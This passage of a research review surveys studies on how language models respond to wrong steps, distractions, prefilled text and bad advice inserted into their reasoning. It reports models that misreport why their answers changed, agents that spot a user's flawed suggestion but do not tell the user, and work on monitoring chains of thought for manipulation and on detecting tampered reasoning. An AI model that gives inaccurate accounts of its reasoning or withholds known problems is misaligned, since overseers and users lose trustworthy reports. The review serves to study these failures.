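Without the inserted sentence, all three models named the item more than 99% of the time. The insertion changed their answers, but the models often gave unrelated explanations, such as wanting a range of scientific fields.

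The true disclosure rates are probably somewhat higher than reported. Hao and colleagues report 30,000 follow-up questions, one for each run with an inserted reason, so they apparently also asked about omissions that had not happened. Counting only the runs that left the item out would raise DeepSeek-R1's rate for plausible reasons from 35% to about 63%, but its rate for hateful reasons only from 5% to about 7%, so the main finding still holds. The requests also had no correct answers, and a model may explain a calculation more accurately than a matter of taste. Still, a model's own account is poor evidence of whether a supplied step influenced it, and comparing its answers with and without the step is more reliable.

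### When the text changes but the dependence may not

Prompting a model to reason more openly may change its written reasoning without making its answer depend on that reasoning. The methods in *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter* (Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore, 2026) describe a change of prompt and no training, although the paper presents the work as a failed attempt to penalise unfaithful reasoning. The prompt told a chat model that its reasoning would be monitored and asked it to write down any thoughts about the evaluator or its own strategy. A program then scored the reasoning from 0 to 100 for signs of manipulation. The average score rose by 5.1 points, which is unsurprising because the prompt had asked for some of the things the program counted.

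To measure dependence, the researchers ran Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small open-weight model, on eight prompts with and without a chain of thought. They replaced the internal activations at the chain's positions with those from the run without a chain, and measured how far the log-probability of a reference answer fell. They also measured the fall after the same replacement at random positions outside the chain. Their score is

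(fall for the chain − fall for other text) / (fall for the chain + fall for other text),

with negative results set to zero. If the two falls are 3 and 1, the score is 0.5. A score of zero means that the chain mattered no more than other text.

Four of the eight prompts scored zero, including both factual questions. The highest score was 0.56, on a logic problem, although the paper's text gives the maximum as 0.375. Before any replacement, the model gave every reference answer a probability below one in 200,000, so the scores describe changes to answers it would almost never write word for word. The study also doesn't compare dependence under the ordinary and monitored prompts. It pilots a way of measuring dependence and provides only weak evidence about how often larger models bypass their reasoning.

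### What to count and what to reward

Training that rewards only right answers gives a model the same reward for correcting a flawed step as for ignoring it. *RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) found signs that such training can make written reasoning less faithful. Its test has 7,186 problems in seven fields, each with a flawed argument for a wrong answer placed at the start of the model's thinking. The model could change its position without penalty only if it identified what was wrong with the earlier text. In two 7-billion-parameter models, adding reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning lowered the faithfulness score, from 60.1% to 46.3% for MiMo-7B and from 61.4% to 50.9% for Olmo-3-7B.

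This score isn't a good training target either, because Han and colleagues' formula also requires the planted argument to change the conclusion of the model's reasoning or its final answer. A model therefore fails if it openly rejects the argument and returns to its original answer, but passes if it follows the argument consistently to a wrong answer. Some of the drop in the score after reinforcement learning could reflect greater resistance to wrong arguments. But across the 12 open-weight models in the main test, inconsistent outputs caused more failures than lack of influence did, so resistance probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

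A tester should record the final answer separately from what the model wrote about the error. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025), for example, checks whether the model declares a mistake in the next step and whether the step after that is correct. A model can also be trained to show the distinction in its output, as in *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026), where it marks a wrong step and then writes a replacement. For free text, the judge should count a repair only when the model identifies the error. In Jia and Mu's comparison, judgments made under the instructions closest to this rule matched the human labels in 84% of cases, compared with 63% under the main instructions.

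Counts of how often a model openly corrects a wrong step also need a control in which the steps are correct, since a model that called every step wrong would get a perfect score. Developers should reward corrections only if they also penalise false objections to correct steps. They should not treat an unchanged answer alone as evidence of checking, because the model may have ignored the step.

### Whether silent correction does any harm

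Someone who only wants the number of apples loses nothing when a model silently returns to 8. A written correction takes longer to produce and read, so a developer could reasonably accept a silent one in a product that shows only the answer.

The case is different when somebody else will use the reasoning, because a student may learn the wrong step from a chain that still contains it, and another model may build on it. The error may not show in the wording. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) predicted from a model's internal activations whether its reasoning was correct, scoring 0.95 where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Yet the models expressed almost as much confidence in wrong reasoning (4.55 out of 5) as in correct reasoning (4.87). An internal sign of error also doesn't mean that the model will fix it. The researchers tried four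 ways of using the signal to correct the reasoning, and all of them failed.

Correct answers that don't mention the supplied error are also a poor guide to how a model will handle harder problems. A developer who took Gemma's results in grade-school mathematics as proof that it checks supplied reasoning would expect it to resist errors in multistep arithmetic too, but it has little resistance to them there.

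## How well current models recover from wrong steps

Most open-weight reasoning models recover from a single wrong step inserted into their chain of thought, at least on problems that are easy for them. Many fail to recover when the inserted text is longer or contains the start of a solution to a different problem. Much of the apparent disagreement between the studies behind these two findings comes from differences in what the researchers inserted and where.

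### After a single wrong step

Von Recum and colleagues edited the nine models' chains in seven ways. Two edits kept the reasoning correct by adding a correct step from another model or paraphrasing everything written so far. Two added noise, either random characters or a paragraph from Wikipedia. The other three could mislead the model: a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact, and a sentence that begins reasoning about an unrelated topic.

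Most of the models still reached the right answer in more than half of their continuations on nearly every problem in mathematics, science and logic. Recovery was weaker after early edits, and weakest in the smallest model, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Apart from paraphrasing, the kind of edit usually made little difference.

The researchers also inserted several wrong steps into the logic problems, letting the model write its own paragraph between them. The smallest model answered 63% of the problems correctly after one wrong step and 46% after five. Accuracy fell from 94% to 85% for a 7-billion-parameter model, but only from 99.8% to 99.1% for the two strongest models, both with 32 billion parameters. All the models had solved these problems beforehand, but the smallest may have solved some by luck, so the wrong steps may not have caused all of its failures.

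Another experiment had models continue each other's reasoning chains after the edit. QwQ-32B, one of the two strongest models, recovered on 97% of problems when it continued the smallest model's chains and on 99% when it continued its own. The smallest model recovered on 67% with QwQ's chains and 65% with its own. Recovery depended almost entirely on which model continued the chain. In *The Handoff Tax*, stronger coding models lost accuracy when they took over from weaker ones, but they were continuing long records of work on hard tasks, whereas this experiment planted a single fault in an easy problem.

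### Doubt, and what recovery costs

After an edit, the models often wrote something like "Wait, no, that's not quite right." Von Recum and colleagues had a language model label whether each of the 20 sentences after an edit questioned the earlier reasoning. In unedited chains, 15% of sentences did. The share rose sharply after noise and misleading text, then returned to normal within about five sentences. Chains that ended in a correct answer contained slightly more doubt than the others.

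That correlation doesn't show that doubt causes recovery, so the researchers also forced doubt by adding the word "Wait" after each edit in the logic problems. When the edit was an unrelated sentence near the start, the share of problems on which models recovered rose by 20.5 percentage points. When it was a wrong step, the gain was less than one point at every position. Models already recovered from most single wrong steps on these problems, so there was little room for improvement. Still, forced doubt most clearly helped models return to the question, and the experiment provides little evidence about whether it helps them find an error.

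Paraphrasing had the opposite effect. The rewritten chains contained fewer expressions of doubt (7% of sentences), the models continued in the same confident style, and accuracy fell. The researchers attribute the fall to the missing doubt, which may be partly right, but some of it could come from changes to the reasoning itself. When they had GPT-5.1 compare samples of the paraphrases with the originals, it flagged 2% to 8% as having changed the reasoning, depending on the subject.

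Recovery also requires extra text, which takes time and money. After a wrong step, eight of the nine models wrote chains that were 9% to 32% longer than their originals, not counting the inserted text. After a Wikipedia paragraph, the same eight wrote chains that were 53% to 665% longer. The average increase for Wikipedia text exceeded 200% at every insertion point, but the smallest model and Phi-4-reasoning-plus account for much of that. Phi-4-reasoning-plus wrote at least four times as much after every kind of edit, including a correct step, so fixing errors can't explain all of its extra text. Paraphrasing shortened seven models' chains by 22% to 62% and more than tripled the length of the other two models' chains.

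### After a longer distraction

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, had reached a much gloomier conclusion. Their main experiments used five models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and questions from mathematics, science and coding. They prepared four kinds of unhelpful text:

- rambling that contains no information about the problem
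- reasoning about an unrelated question
- reasoning about a slightly altered version of the question
- an attempt at the right question that ends in a wrong answer

They first showed the models a question with one of these texts and asked whether the text was any use. Most models recognised the rambling and the unrelated reasoning with high accuracy. They were poor at recognising failed attempts, much worse than at answering the same questions themselves.

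The researchers then placed the text at the start of the model's own thinking and let it continue. All four kinds of text lowered accuracy, and in the worst case a model lost 92% of its original accuracy. The models could identify unrelated reasoning when asked about it, but they often continued it when it was placed in their own thinking.

The researchers read 30 failures by the 70-billion-parameter model that followed short unrelated passages. In 28 of them, the model carried on with the unrelated problem. In 29, it paused at least once to reconsider, but only rechecked details of its current work and never noticed that it was solving the wrong problem. A tester who counted expressions of doubt would therefore have wrongly judged these chains of reasoning careful.

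Explicitly instructing the models to look for mistakes made almost no difference. Adding "But wait, let me think again" to the inserted text helped more, raising accuracy by 15 to 34 percentage points when that text was a failed attempt or a complete chain of reasoning about an altered question. Even then, the models reached at most about half the accuracy they had without the inserted text.

How well a model finds errors when asked also depends on the task. von Recum and colleagues gave models an existing test in which they had to locate the first mistake in a finished chain of reasoning. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B was right in 89% of multistep arithmetic cases but only 31% of word sorting cases. OpenAI's o3, a closed model, scored 91% and 64%.

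Li and Goyal also tested models with unrelated reasoning. They took part of a model's correct chain and added the phrase "Wait. Let me think", followed by the first fifth of the same model's reasoning about a different question. If the model continued that reasoning to the end, it would answer the wrong question. On mathematics questions that all 15 of their models had solved in eight out of eight attempts, average accuracy fell to 74.9%. On coding questions, the average was 59.1%.

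The table shows eight of the models. The second column gives average accuracy on five ordinary mathematics tests, and the other two give the percentage of distracted chains that still reached the right answer.

| Model | Ordinary tests | Recovery, all positions | Recovery, distraction at the very start |
|---|---|---|---|
| AM-Thinking-32B | 82.6 | 33.4 | 16.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.0 | 71.8 | 32.5 |
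| QwQ-32B | 80.5 | 79.7 | 53.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 79.1 | 85.9 | 71.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 72.3 | 69.8 | 21.0 |
| LIMO-32B | 67.3 | 29.3 | 18.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 59.9 | 98.4 | 97.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 47.5 | 60.6 | 44.0 |

AM-Thinking-32B scored highest on the ordinary tests but recovered from wrong steps about a third as often as Qwen3-1.7B, a much smaller model that scored 23 points lower. A developer who chose a model by these scores would miss this weakness. Models of the same size had very different recovery rates, so the differences probably come from training.

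### Where the text goes in

Much of the disagreement comes from where the text was inserted. Yang and colleagues always inserted it before the model had written anything, while Li and Goyal tried five positions. The middle column below averages Li and Goyal's results for the 15 models. The last column comes from a second run, described below, in which they kept the first paragraph of the model's original reasoning.

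| Share of the model's chain before the distraction | Recovery (%) | Recovery with the opening paragraph kept (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 55.9 | 84.5 |
| 20% | 76.7 | 87.4 |
| 40% | 80.0 | 89.2 |
| 60% | 80.6 | 91.0 |
| 80% | 81.1 | 78.7 |

An early distraction does most of its harm when it comes at the very start of the model's chain of reasoning. Once the model has written a fifth of its chain, delaying the distraction further makes little difference. This seems odd at first, because models usually just restate the problem in their opening lines and rarely solve much of it there.

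Li and Goyal suspected that restating the question gives the model something to return to, so they reran the test with the opening paragraph kept. Recovery from a distraction at the start rose by 29 points. The restatement adds no information because the question is still in the prompt, so if it helps, it must be because the question is now part of the model's own reasoning.

Something besides the restatement probably changed the results in the second run, so the restatement's true benefit may be smaller than 29 points. Recovery also rose by about 10 points at the next three positions, where the chain should already have contained its opening paragraph in the first run. At the 80% position, recovery fell slightly on average, and for Qwen3-30B-A3B it fell from 95.5% to 66.0%.

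Von Recum and colleagues made their earliest cut at 10% of the chain, by which point most models had probably restated the question. They criticised the 2025 experiment by Yang and colleagues for leaving out the model's own reasoning, which they considered unrealistic and closer to an attack. That criticism is fair for accidents in the middle of a task, but a program that starts a model off with another model's notes would create the situation that Yang and colleagues tested.

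### Length, authorship and easy problems

The amount of inserted text also matters. Von Recum and colleagues used an unrelated opening of one sentence, whereas a fifth of a reasoning chain can run to many paragraphs. Nearly everything in the model's context still concerns the original question after one odd sentence, but after many paragraphs the most likely continuation may be more text like the insertion.

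Past a certain length, however, adding more distracting text lowers recovery only slightly. When Li and Goyal lengthened the distraction from one fifth to two fifths of the other chain, average recovery over the same four positions fell from 51% to 47%. They used a separate set of questions for each model.

The source of the distracting text hardly mattered. Average recovery was 74.4% when Li and Goyal took the text from five other models, compared with 74.9% when they took it from the tested model. So a match with the model's own writing style was not the reason models followed the distraction. Having its own reasoning about the right question already in the chain seems to protect a model.

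The use of easy problems can't explain why von Recum and colleagues got better results than Li and Goyal, whose 74.9% also comes from easy problems that every model solved eight times out of eight. Both sets of results therefore overstate how well models recover on harder problems. Average recovery was 54% on the separate question sets, which include problems that a model solves only some of the time. Qwen3-8B, for example, recovered in 78% of cases on problems it always solved and in 45% on problems it had solved once in eight attempts. The inserted text isn't responsible for the whole drop, because a model would sometimes fail those harder problems without it.

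### Whether larger models recover better

The studies' results differ most on whether larger models recover better. Larger models did better in tests by von Recum and colleagues. When Yang and colleagues inserted a short passage of unrelated reasoning, the smallest model scored 1.3 times as high as the largest, and smaller models also tended to do better in two other model families. This pattern weakened as the passage grew longer and disappeared when the researchers inserted a complete chain of reasoning.

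Where the distraction appears may explain part of this. All three groups tested models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and Li and Goyal give results by position for two of them built the same way. When the distraction came at the start, the 1.5-billion-parameter model recovered in 44% of cases and the 32-billion model in only 21%. When it came after 60% of the chain, the smaller model recovered in 67% and the larger in 90.5%. Yang and colleagues tested only the start, where the larger model is worse, and von Recum and colleagues tested only later positions, where it is better.

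The explanation doesn't fit every model family. Qwen3-1.7B recovered more often than Qwen3-32B at all five positions. But the two models also differ in how they were trained. The smaller one was trained on larger models' outputs, and the larger one with reinforcement learning.

The type of inserted text probably matters too. A model has to be good at the problem to notice that 40 − 7 is not 89, and larger models usually are. But it can notice that it has drifted into another problem just by looking back at the question. Every model in these experiments can do that, but some don't, and a buyer can't infer from a model's size or test scores that it will.

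### Which errors do the most damage

Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, compared five kinds of change to short solutions of grade-school word problems. They gave 13 models, several of them closed, the beginning of a solution and had them finish it. The changes were:

- an equation with a wrong result
- a quantity converted to another unit, such as minutes to seconds
- a false equation that "the problem author thinks" is right, added after the correct one
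- missing steps, followed by a request for the answer
- irrelevant facts among correct steps

The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with an unaltered solution.

| Model | Wrong result | Changed unit | False claim by the author | Missing steps | Irrelevant facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | −58 | −33 | −7 | −15 | −6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −56 | −11 | −7 | 0 | +2 |
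| GPT-4o-mini | −25 | −20 | +2 | 0 | −4 |
| Qwen3 235B | −3 | −7 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT 5.2 | −7 | −8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +1 | −3 | −4 | 0 | +1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +1 | −2 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Average of all 13 | −18.0 | −8.6 | −2.8 | −2.2 | −0.4 |

Wrong results did by far the most damage in small models. In one problem, the supplied solution wrongly gave 42 + 14 as 54. GPT-4o-mini halved 54 and answered 27 instead of 28. In another, Gemini 3 Flash called a wrong figure a typo, recalculated it and answered correctly.

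The false claim attributed to the author did much less harm than a wrong result, probably because the correct equation was still there. The models seldom preferred a false result when the true one appeared next to it. In a real pipeline the true result is often missing, so the first column is a better guide to what happens when an earlier stage makes a mistake.

The unit changes are harder to interpret. Many were valid conversions, and some of the questions didn't specify a unit, so a model could be marked wrong for a correct answer expressed in seconds. The abstract of *Fragile Thoughts* reports losses of 20% to 30% from unit changes even in the largest models, but the paper's results show losses of 1 to 8 points for those models.

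Aravindan and Kejriwal also fitted a line relating accuracy loss to model size, and concluded that resistance to wrong results improves strongly with scale. The contrast between the smallest and largest models supports this. The exact slope means little, because they had to assume the unpublished sizes of the closed models. None of the losses in the largest models was statistically significant, so the 7-point loss for GPT 5.2 may be due to chance.

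These are favourable conditions for a large model. The solutions had 3 to 10 steps, the problems were easy for it, and some of the planted results were absurd, such as a negative number of gallons in a tank. Near-perfect scores here don't show that Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 3 Flash would catch a plausible error in a long derivation.

### Whether models can build on correct steps

In the other half of their study, Li and Goyal supplied correct reasoning and measured guidability. They took reasoning chains from three strong open-weight models, cut them off at 20% to 80% of their length, and placed them at the start of a weaker model's thinking. For mathematics, they tested 10 weaker models, each on problems it could rarely or never solve alone.

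On the mathematics problems that were this hard for all 10 models, no model solved more than 9.2%. On question sets chosen separately for each model, the scores ranged from 20% to 35%. These scores overstate the models' ability to build on the guiding texts, because on average 18.6% of the texts already contained the correct answer. R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, for example, scored 28.4%, and 25.6% of its guiding texts contained the answer.

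The models didn't always copy the guiding text either, and sometimes rejected a right answer in it and moved towards a wrong one. The text's unfamiliar style was probably not the obstacle, since all 15 models stayed above 98% when they received the same kind of help on problems they could already solve. The weaker models apparently couldn't judge or extend reasoning that was beyond them. Training them to be more suspicious might therefore make them reject some correct answers they now accept.

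Scores were higher in coding, from 21% to 47% on the shared problems. But when Li and Goyal supplied a long guiding text and made the model answer immediately, it usually did at least as well as when it could continue reasoning, so the gain came mostly from what the guide had already written.

The small models in *Reasoning that Travels* benefited much more from partial chains. One likely reason is that Li and Goyal excluded every problem that a model could solve with any regularity, and a hint is most likely to be enough on those problems.

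### Bad advice from a user

Yang and colleagues had to leave out OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet because outsiders can't insert text into these closed models' reasoning. Researchers can still put bad advice in the user's message. *XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, did this with five closed models working as agents that could use tools and act over many steps.

The name refers to the XY problem, in which someone asks for help with their attempted solution X instead of their real problem Y. The researchers took tasks from six existing tests and added a confident but wrong suggestion to each, such as "I think the issue is in..." followed by the wrong file. Most of the suggestions were written by a language model that could see the correct solution, so that they would be plausible but wrong. The original task did not change, and the agent could ignore the suggestion.

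The table gives the relative change in score. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on command-line tasks fell from 67.4% to 36.0%, a relative drop of about 47%.

| Task | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT 5.5 | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | −11.2% | −22.7% | −26.5% | −37.2% | −25.9% |
| Software repair | −16.1% | −20.5% | −10.5% | −9.2% | −10.9% |
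| Longer software repair | −16.2% | −16.5% | +2.4% | −20.3% | −30.8% |
| Command-line tasks | −9.1% | −24.2% | −20.0% | −34.4% | −46.7% |
| Expert questions | −8.7% | −15.9% | −6.3% | −11.6% | −11.2% |
| Finding and combining information with tools | −6.0% | −20.6% | −17.8% | −18.0% | −26.2% |

All five models lost accuracy on almost every kind of task. These losses are much larger than most of those *Fragile Thoughts* reports for comparable models, which suggests that a strong model can catch an incorrect sum and still follow plausible but wrong advice about where a bug is. Comparisons between the five models are less certain because each model received suggestions it had written itself on the expert questions, but only the Gemini models did on the command-line tasks.

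To isolate the effect of the bad advice, Wu and colleagues also counted only the tasks that each model had solved without it. Most of the losses are larger by this measure. Claude Opus 4.8 failed 25.5% of the command-line tasks it had solved before, but its overall score fell by only 9.1%, so it must have solved some tasks with the advice that it had failed without it. Agents' results vary from run to run, so some of the new failures were probably due to chance, and the overall change is the more reliable figure.

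When the researchers told two Gemini models to follow the suggestions in software repair, the models still solved 50% and 61% of the tasks, because they could run tests and correct themselves. An agent that can check its work can recover from a bad start more easily than a model that can only reread its own text.

In the customer-service tasks, the user might give bad advice, for example by insisting that an upgrade to business class would solve everything. A language model that read the agents' thinking found that it identified the flaw or the relevant rule in 92% of cases on average. Yet in 23% to 34% of those cases, the three Gemini models didn't tell the user. Yang and colleagues similarly found that models could identify unhelpful text but still failed to act on it.

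Wu and colleagues also sorted the cases across tasks in which agents wrongly followed advice. Most often the agent accepted the suggestion without examining it, which accounted for 54% of these cases in Gemini 3.1 Pro and 89% in GPT 5.5. In others the agent expressed doubt but complied anyway, which accounted for 19% of Claude Opus 4.8's cases, the highest share of the five models, and 2% of GPT 5.5's. These are shares of each model's failures, so Claude's higher figure doesn't mean that it gave in more often.

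A general warning about misguided requests reduced the losses in most of the tests where the researchers tried it. It cut Gemini 3.7 Flash's loss in customer service from 26.5% to 7.3%, but hardly helped in software repair. When the researchers instead told the agents exactly which suggestion to ignore, most of the remaining losses disappeared, which confirms that the suggestions had caused those losses.

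*XYEval* has no condition in which the user's suggestion is right. The results show that these closed models accept bad advice too readily, but training them to do well on this test alone could easily make them worse at taking good advice.

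## How the apparent author of a step affects checking

In the apple problem, the wrong step "she buys 7 more" could appear in the model's own earlier reasoning, in the user's message or in a message from another model. Models correct the same error far more often in a user's message than in their own output. When the error comes from other models, how those models are described affects how readily a model follows it.

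### The same error in two places

In *Self-Correction Bench*, Ken Tsui gave models questions with wrong answers or faulty solutions and changed only where the faulty text appeared. The text either followed the question in the user's message or was prefilled in the model's own reply. In one example, a model whose reply began by saying that 1 + 1 is 3 ended its turn without correcting the error. When the user's message contained the same statement, the model objected and answered 2.

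Tsui tested 14 open-weight models that either had no thinking mode or had it switched off. The models answered 286 trivial questions, such as which letter comes after A, along with 1,313 grade-school word problems and 448 harder mathematics problems. GPT-4.1 had inserted the mistakes in the word problems, while those in the harder set were made by language models attempting the problems. The table gives the average percentage of questions the models still answered correctly.

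| Where the error appeared | Trivial questions | Word problems | Harder mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's message | 91.0 | 88.1 | 62.0 |
| Model's own output | 49.9 | 18.3 | 20.0 |
| Model's own output, followed by "Wait" | 95.7 | 79.6 | 50.4 |
| Model's own output, followed by "But" | 92.2 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Model's own output, followed by "However" | 89.7 | 60.2 | 43.8 |

Tsui calls the gap between the first two rows the self-correction blind spot and defines it as

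1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's own output) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message).

A model that scores 80% when the user makes the error and 20% when it seems to have made the error itself has a blind spot of 75%. The average blind spot across the 14 models was 64.5%. Lack of knowledge can't explain this gap, since the models could correct the same errors in the user's message. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% without any training.

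Reasoning models had a small or even negative blind spot, which fits the small benefit that von Recum and colleagues got from forcing doubt after a wrong step. Results on the trivial questions varied widely among the 14 other models. Llama 4 Scout corrected 98% of the errors in its own output, while Qwen3-14B with thinking switched off corrected 0.4%.

Two closed models that accepted prefills had the same weakness. The blind spot was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Sonnet 4 corrected nearly every trivial error in the user's message but only 43% of those in its own output. Both models are now old, and newer Claude models don't accept prefills.

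The apparent author may not be the only cause of the gap. A model is expected to reply to a user's message, but it can stop when it has apparently just written "The answer is 3." itself. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate the effect of the author from that of the text's position. "Wait" may therefore help partly because it makes the model write more, which would also explain why "But" and "However" help.

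The 64.5% figure also doesn't measure how often models miss their own mistakes in ordinary use. Tsui took errors that three small models had made and left uncorrected, and moved them into the user's message. The models then corrected only 4% to 11% of them. They may have lacked the knowledge to correct the rest. Presenting an error as someone else's seems to help mainly when the model has that knowledge.

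### Why a model's own text escapes checking

Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data and, as evidence, counts words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait", "But" and "Hmm". In five widely used collections of ordinary training examples, the median example contained none of these words. In two collections of reasoning models' outputs, the medians were 30 and 170. Reasoning outputs are also much longer, which probably accounts for part of the difference.

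A training experiment gives stronger evidence. Tsui fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 reasoning outputs, more than 98% of them from outside mathematics, which reduced the model's blind spot by 76%. On the word problems, its accuracy after an error in its own output rose from 1.9% to 36.3%, but its accuracy after an error in the user's message fell from 65.2% to 55.6%. Because the blind spot is a ratio, this loss also lowered it, so the 76% figure overstates the improvement.

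Tsui also looked for the effect in the internal activations of two small models. The activations at the end of each error differed depending on whether the error was in the user's turn or the model's. Tsui averaged this difference and subtracted it while the models processed errors in their own output, which moved the activations closer to those for errors in the user's turn. On the word problems, accuracy rose from 1.9% to 31.4% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 19.0% to 60.8% in Qwen 2.5-7B. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect. Whether these models correct an error therefore depends partly on whose turn it is in.

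Adding "Wait" hardly moved the activations in this direction, so it must work mostly in some other way. Tsui suggests that models learned during pretraining that such words often come before rechecking.

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, offer a mathematical explanation instead. They treat an error as a small disturbance in the model's activations, which each further step of generation can enlarge or shrink. Multiplying the effects of all the steps gives one matrix. Its spectral radius, ρ, is the size of its largest eigenvalue, and determines whether a disturbance grows or fades when the matrix acts on it repeatedly. According to the theory, a model has a blind spot exactly when ρ is at least 1. A word such as "Wait" restores correction if its strength, κ, is greater than

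(1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ).

These two claims are inconsistent. If ρ is 0.5, the word needs a strength above 0.33, but under the theory such a model has no blind spot to remove. If ρ is 1.2, the model has a blind spot, but the threshold is −0.09. Since κ cannot be negative, any word would then restore correction, yet "But" and "However" worked less well than "Wait" on Tsui's word problems.

The theory also treats the user's error as fixed text and the model's error as arising during generation, but Tsui inserted both as text. Petrova and Vejsiu report that their predictions come within about 3% of measured blind spots, but this doesn't resolve the contradiction. The training-data explanation has better support, because when Tsui changed the data, the behaviour changed too.

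### Which labels raise trust

When several models work together, the program that connects them often labels each message with its author. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, tested how such labels affect 12 open-weight models on nine sets of questions. Each model saw the same wrong answer from seven other participants. The researchers measured conformity, the share of trials in which the model switched from its own answer to the group's.

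Conformity was 13.3% when the prompt didn't specify who the participants were. The table shows how it changed when the prompt placed them in the same group as the model or in a different one.

| How the prompt divided the participants | Conformity with the model's own group (%) | Conformity with the other group (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Group Blue and Group Green, with no stated meaning | 16.4 | 4.2 |
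| AI assistants and humans | 17.4 | 11.8 |
| The model's own family and GPT models | 16.4 | 6.9 |

The increases for the model's own group are small, and the one for its own family could be due to chance. The reductions are mostly larger. Surprisingly, the meaningless colour label reduced conformity the most.

Models didn't clearly discount answers from humans, since the drop from 13.3% to 11.8% could be due to chance. Soffer and colleagues suggest that training teaches models to defer to people, or that models already treat unlabelled participants as human.

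Calling the participants "safety-aligned" raised trust more than any group label. Conformity rose to 19.6% when the prompt described them this way without mentioning the model's own status, and fell to 6.2% when it described them as not safety-aligned. The prompt gave no evidence that the safety-aligned group was better at answering the questions.

In another experiment, one participant gave the correct answer while the majority gave a wrong one. When the majority belonged to the model's own group and the dissenter did not, the dissent raised conformity to the wrong answer from 16.7% with no dissenter to 21.4%.

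Asking the models to write out their reasoning before answering cut conformity with unlabelled participants from 13.3% to 6.7%. It also removed most of the effect of the labels. Conformity was 8.1% with the model's own group and 5.6% with the other group, and neither figure differed reliably from 6.7%. The colour labels still had a small effect.

Models that conformed less were not necessarily checking more. Soffer and colleagues note that a model that rejects an outside group's answer is discounting the source without verifying anything. Every majority in the experiment was wrong, so the results can't distinguish discounting the source from checking the answer. Reasoning may have a similar drawback. Soffer and colleagues cite Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), who found that a chain of thought made models less willing to accept a correct consensus.

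### How often models notice inserted text

A model that recognised a planted step as foreign could be more suspicious of it, even inside its own output. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested for such recognition using harmless preferences, such as indie or blockbuster games. They kept only questions on which a model made the same choice in seven different wordings. They then inserted text arguing for one of the two options and asked the model whether any of its earlier output had come from someone else.

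Claude Opus 4.5 flagged 9% to 35% of the insertions that opposed its preference, and none of its own unaltered replies. The rate was lowest when the insertion was a complete earlier reply and highest when it was presented as the start of the model's thinking. The latter appeared in the visible reply, not in the model's hidden reasoning. Four of the eight models in this experiment, including all three open-weight ones, almost never flagged anything.

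The wording of the question strongly affects detection. With the most helpful prompt, Opus 4.5 flagged 95% of the insertions presented as thinking. Warning models beforehand also raised detection, but made them flag more of their own text as inserted.

Models rarely mention, unless asked, that their earlier turns have been replaced. Wang and colleagues replaced earlier assistant turns in ordinary conversations and told 14 models to continue. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever remarked on the replacement, and they seldom did so.

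Even when a model correctly says it did not write something, this may not show that it recognises its own work. In records of software repair, Gemini models and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim successful attempts as their own than failed ones. Claude Opus 4.6 denied writing nearly every attempt, including most of its own successful ones. In some records, Opus 4.5 cited hidden formatting tags that the testing software had added by accident.

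Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, tested whether four large open-weight reasoning models could tell when their chains of thought had been edited. The researchers edited half of the chains, so guessing would score 50%. The models did no better than chance unless they were warned that someone might have edited the chain, and even then they usually did only slightly better. Many of the results with a warning were not statistically distinguishable from guessing. In most tests on science and general knowledge, the models couldn't reliably tell that the second half of a chain was missing.

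The models detected edits to other models' reasoning chains about as well as edits to their own. Napa and colleagues conclude that models notice odd reasoning in general and have no special knowledge of how they themselves reason.

The researchers also told the models what kind of edit they had made and asked where it was. On general-knowledge questions, the models located an irrelevant inserted step in 42.5% to 89.5% of cases but almost never located a deleted or paraphrased step. In a separate detection test, accuracy fell well below chance when the inserted step was on topic but did not follow from the rest. A plausible wrong step is probably more like that kind of step than like an irrelevant remark. However, none of the edits was designed to introduce a false calculation, so the study doesn't measure how often models notice one.

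### Why noticing and resisting are separate

Wang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes noticed an insertion and followed it anyway, and sometimes returned to its own view without noticing the insertion. The table covers insertions that opposed the model's preference and gives percentages of all trials.

| Where the text appeared | Flagged it but followed it | Did not flag it but resisted it |
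|---|---|---|
| Start of the visible answer | 28 | 12 |
| A complete earlier reply | 4 | 28 |
| Start of the thinking | 11 | 25 |

Noticing inserted text and resisting it can depend on different features of the text. When another model rephrased an insertion without changing its argument, the odds that Opus 4.5 flagged it rose almost fivefold, but its resistance hardly changed. Whether the insertion opposed the model's preference had a very large effect on resistance and a much smaller one on flagging. Gemini 3 Flash did not fit this pattern, since it was more likely to flag text that opposed its preference, but rephrasing did not affect how often it flagged the text.

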